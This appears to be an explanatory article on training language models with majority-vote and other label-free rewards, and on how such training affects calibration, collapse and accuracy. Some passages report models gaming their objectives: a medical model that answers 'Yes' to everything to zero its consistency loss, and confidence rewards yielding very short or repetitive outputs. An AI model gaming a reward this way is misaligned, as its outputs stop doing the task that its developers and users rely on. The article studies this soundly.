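Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the third step a mathematical basis with a proposition that, under a majority-vote reward, the probability of the model's initially most probable answer tends to 1. If that answer is wrong, the model still ends up certain of it.

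A short calculation shows why, for a model with a separate logit for each possible answer to one question. Let $p_1$ be the probability of the leading answer. With enough samples, this answer wins every vote, so the expected reward is $p_1$. Its derivatives with respect to the logits are

$$\frac{\partial p_1}{\partial z_1} = p_1(1-p_1), \qquad \frac{\partial p_1}{\partial z_k} = -p_1 p_k \quad \text{for every other answer } k.$$

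Training raises the leading logit and lowers all the others, so the leader stays in front. The push only disappears when $p_1$ reaches 1.

Most reinforcement learning for language models also penalises distance from the initial model, and this can stop the process early. If the penalty is a KL divergence with weight $\beta$, the best possible model after training has

$$\frac{p_1'}{1-p_1'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}.$$

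With $\beta = 1$, an answer that starts at probability 0.40 stops at 0.64. The proposition's limit of 1 therefore holds only if the penalty is absent, negligible, or measured from a reference that moves with the model.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) analyses the version with a moving reference model. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) In its theorem, the penalty in each round is measured from the previous round's model, so the odds can multiply with every round. With $\beta = 1$ and full optimisation each time, a probability of 0.40 rises to 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93.

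The theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes and that its probability rises in every round. These assumptions are not quite enough to prove the result, which also needs steps that don't shrink too quickly. For example, a probability that went from 0.5 to 0.55, then to 0.575, and kept halving its steps would rise forever without passing 0.6. The geometric speed in the theorem also assumes full optimisation in each round, whereas real training takes one partial step per round.

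The assumption about the majority matters more in practice. With only eight samples, an answer with a probability of 0.35 will often beat one with a probability of 0.40. Training on other questions can also change which answer is more probable, because the model uses the same weights for every question.

### A worked example

Suppose a model's most common answer is right on 60 of 100 questions, and agreement is perfectly calibrated before training. On the 50 easier questions, agreement is 80% and the most common answer is right on 40. On the 50 harder questions, agreement is 40% and the most common answer is right on 20. If training never changes which answer is most common, that answer is still right on 60 questions afterward. The middle row of the table shows the case where training multiplies the odds of each most common answer by four.

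| Stage | Agreement, easier and harder questions | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% and 40% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Partway | 94% and 73% | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| Full convergence | 100% and 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

At full convergence, agreement is 100% on every question and accuracy is 60%. A user who treats agreement as confidence would see every answer as certain and couldn't tell which 40% are wrong.

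The same training improves single answers. Before training, one sampled answer matches a correct majority answer on 40% of questions on average. After convergence, this rises to 60%, because every sample now matches the vote. Single answers become as accurate as the vote, but training removes the disagreement that made the vote informative.

Partway through training, the AUROC has not changed. The easier questions still have higher agreement, so an engineer with labelled data could map 94% back to 80% and 73% back to 40%. In practice, the number of samples limits how well this correction works. If the leading answer has a probability of 0.95, 16 samples all agree 44% of the time, and at 0.99 they all agree 85% of the time. As agreement in both groups approaches 1, a user needs many more samples to tell them apart.

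The example also assumes that agreement was calibrated at the start. If the leading answer's accuracy had been far higher than its agreement rate, some sharpening would have improved calibration before further sharpening made it worse.

### Rise and collapse

He and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, majority-vote training matched and sometimes beat training on verified answers on three contests. Then accuracy on the contests fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising. Changing the training settings only delayed the collapse. With the most stable combination of settings they found, it came after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

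They also compared majority vote with four confidence rewards. Performance declined slowly with majority vote and with a reward called self-certainty. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made the model write very short responses, since each extra token lowers that probability. Two entropy rewards led to repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. These last failures come from rewarding predictable tokens more than consistent answers, so high token-level confidence doesn't necessarily mean that the model would give the same answer again.

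He and colleagues examined the third step directly by training the model on 25 problems, one at a time, with an entropy reward. In 22 cases, the model became more confident in the answer it already preferred, whether that answer was right or wrong. In the other three, its preferred answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

Training on 32 or 128 problems for 600 steps caused no collapse, but training on 512 or more did. He et al. suggest that a small set changes the model only locally. After training on 32 problems, the model's outputs had moved about half as far from the original model's as after training on 512. Accuracy on two contests rose even when they chose 32 problems on which nearly all the majority answers were wrong and the model was converging on wrong answers to them.

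Another of their experiments seems to show the same thing, but the evidence is weaker. After training on six problems where the rewarded answer was mostly wrong, the model solved two unseen problems it had previously got wrong. These were the same two that had switched from wrong to right in the 25-problem experiment, so the model was evidently already close to solving them.

Models also collapsed at very different points in training. He et al. define the point of collapse as the step at which fewer than 1% of the majority-vote rewards match the rewards that the true answers would give. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, seven models collapsed at steps ranging from 14 to 195. Models that collapsed later also gained more from training on verified answers, which fits the view that agreement was a better guide to correctness in those models from the start.

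Zhang and colleagues tried to slow the decline with a reward that favours solutions whose intermediate steps already point to their final answer, and adds a bonus for unusual reasoning. In their training runs, this reward agreed with the correct answers more consistently than majority vote. Final accuracy was only slightly higher, with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scoring 68.2% on the 500 competition problems, compared with 67.8% after majority-vote training. Like majority vote, the new reward uses no labels, so it could in principle strengthen a wrong answer if the model's intermediate steps consistently point to it.

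### Why wrong votes can still help

The calculation for a single question cannot explain why training on wrong answers would improve other answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, October 2026) offered an explanation based on the batch of questions used in each training step.

Every question in a batch contributes a gradient, and the model's weights move by the sum. When the majority is right, the majority-vote gradient equals the verified one. The two sums differ only through questions with a wrong majority. Suppose the verified gradients of $B$ questions share a common part of length $\mu$, a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the questions have a wrong majority, and each wrong majority adds an error of length $s$. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel, and

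$$\frac{\text{length of summed errors}}{\text{length of summed signal}} \approx \frac{s}{\mu}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{B}}.$$

With 256 questions, a wrong majority answer on 30% of them, and errors five times as long as the common part, the ratio is only 0.17. If the errors share a direction, a larger batch does not reduce the ratio, because the errors add up as fast as the signal.

Wilson and colleagues measured these gradients in five models at the start of training. They estimated the cosine between the expected majority-vote update and the expected verified-reward update, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The estimate was 1 within its margin of error for every model. They then deliberately corrupted the verified rewards for one model. The cosine stayed at 1 when they reversed 20% of the rewards at random, but fell to 0.29 when they chose which 20% to reverse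 by a rule based on response length. When they reversed 31% by that rule, the cosine was negative.

A question's own gradient therefore has little influence on its answer, accounting for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions. To a first approximation, the majority-vote update still raised the expected verified reward on 82% of them. This weakens the third step of the argument, because even when training rewards the wrong answer to a question, the other questions in the batch may push the model towards the right one.

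The same effect appeared on held-out problems. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of 134 difficult competition problems. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on other problems, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as fresh samples from an unchanged model would produce by chance.

After 20 steps of majority-vote training, the expected updates from the two rewards still pointed in the same direction, but the two kinds of training gave different results on held-out problems. On all 500 competition problems, the majority answer over 64 samples was right 74.7% of the time before training, 77.2% after majority-vote training and 84.5% after verified training. The accuracy of single answers rose by similar amounts, 23.7 points with majority-vote training and 26.2 points with verified training. Majority-vote training thus mostly brought single answers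 closer to the existing majority answer, as in the worked example, and also made the majority answer slightly more accurate.

Wilson and colleagues' runs lasted only about 20 steps, so they don't contradict the later collapse that He and colleagues saw. Over nine consecutive steps, the errors of the majority-vote updates built up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. A small shared part of these errors could matter over hundreds of steps, though nobody has shown that it causes the collapse.

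### Accuracy and entropy are not calibration

The fourth step, that agreement becomes a worse guide to correctness, has the least direct evidence. He and colleagues track reward, accuracy and entropy in their main experiments, and Wilson and colleagues track gradients and accuracy. Neither group's main results include ECE, a Brier score or an AUROC for agreement before and after training.

In Wilson and colleagues' majority-vote run, the gap between the average reward and the accuracy of single answers grew from 0.09 to 0.15, while with verified rewards it stayed between 0.09 and 0.10. The average reward is the average agreement with the majority, so the wider gap means that more of the samples agreed with wrong majority answers. This gap is similar to the signed calibration error, which compares agreement with the accuracy of the majority answer instead.

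He and colleagues define collapse as fewer than 1% of the rewards matching the true ones. Almost every response is then either a wrong answer that won the vote or a right answer that lost it, so the majority must be wrong on practically every question. If nearly all the samples also agree, as the rising reward suggests, agreement as a measure of confidence overstates accuracy by close to 100 percentage points. This estimate is for a model after collapse, and calibration during the earlier, useful phase remains unmeasured.

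Prabhudesai and colleagues conclude that their model is well calibrated overall, but they report no calibration measure. Their evidence is that accuracy and confidence rose together during training. The two could be strongly correlated even if the model became more overconfident, for example if confidence rose from 70% to 95% while accuracy rose from 50% to 60%. They acknowledge that confident errors could make their method fail badly. They also found that confidence in the tokens of the final answer tracked accuracy less well than confidence over the last part of the response, so different measures of the model's confidence can behave differently.

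Entropy is not a substitute either, because a model can vary its wording more and still reach the same answer more often. In Wilson and colleagues' majority-vote run, the model's entropy rose sharply after step 15, while the votes on final answers had been growing more concentrated.

Verified rewards don't guarantee calibrated agreement. Suppose a model can narrow a type of question down to two answers, one right 60% of the time and the other 40%. If it gives the first with probability $p$, its expected verified reward is

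$$0.6p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2p,$$

which is highest at $p = 1$. Log loss on the same questions would be lowest at $p = 0.6$. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one is not a proper scoring rule for the model's probabilities, so it too favours certainty. Majority-vote training adds a further problem, because it can make the model certain of an answer that the evidence in its training data contradicts. A fair test would measure the calibration of agreement after both kinds of training, on questions that neither run had used.

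### Training on paraphrases

Other methods train a language model to give the same output when the wording of a prompt changes. As with classifiers, the effect on confidence depends on whether the target is soft or hard.

Guard models screen what users ask a chatbot and what it replies. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, November 2025) trained guard models to give paraphrases similar scores and reported that ECE fell by up to 40%. Each training target combined the guard model's own scores for a set of paraphrases, using a rule that accounts for skewed scores. Plain averages and medians could make the models less safe. For example, if three wordings of a harmful request score 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 and the fourth scores 0.9, the median is 0.15, and training on it would teach the model to miss the request in every wording.

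The lower ECE fits the analysis of averaging over neighbouring inputs. The right verdict is the same for every paraphrase, so differences between their scores are mostly noise, and combining the scores removes some of it without requiring the model to be certain. But the targets contain no human labels, so they can't correct an error that all the paraphrases share. The 40% is also the best case, not the typical one.

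If the loss uses no labels, a model can minimize it without doing the task. In a March 2026 study of a medical vision-language model, which answers questions about medical images, training on a consistency loss alone led the model to answer "Yes" to every question. Such a model gives the same answer however a question is worded, so its consistency loss is zero. On a test with equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" questions, it would be right half the time, and if it were also certain of every answer, its ECE would be 0.5.

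Researchers also use consistency training to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to adopt the user's stated opinion. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan et al., 2025) trained a model to respond to a prompt containing a misleading cue as it had responded to the same prompt without the cue. Another version matched the model's internal activations instead of its words. The paper measured how often the model followed the cue, which is a test of stability rather than calibration.

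The effect of such training on confidence should depend on how engineers choose the target response. If they sample it at random, the model can stay as unsure on the altered prompt as it was on the plain one. If they always use the most likely response, it acts as a hard target and trains the model to be certain.
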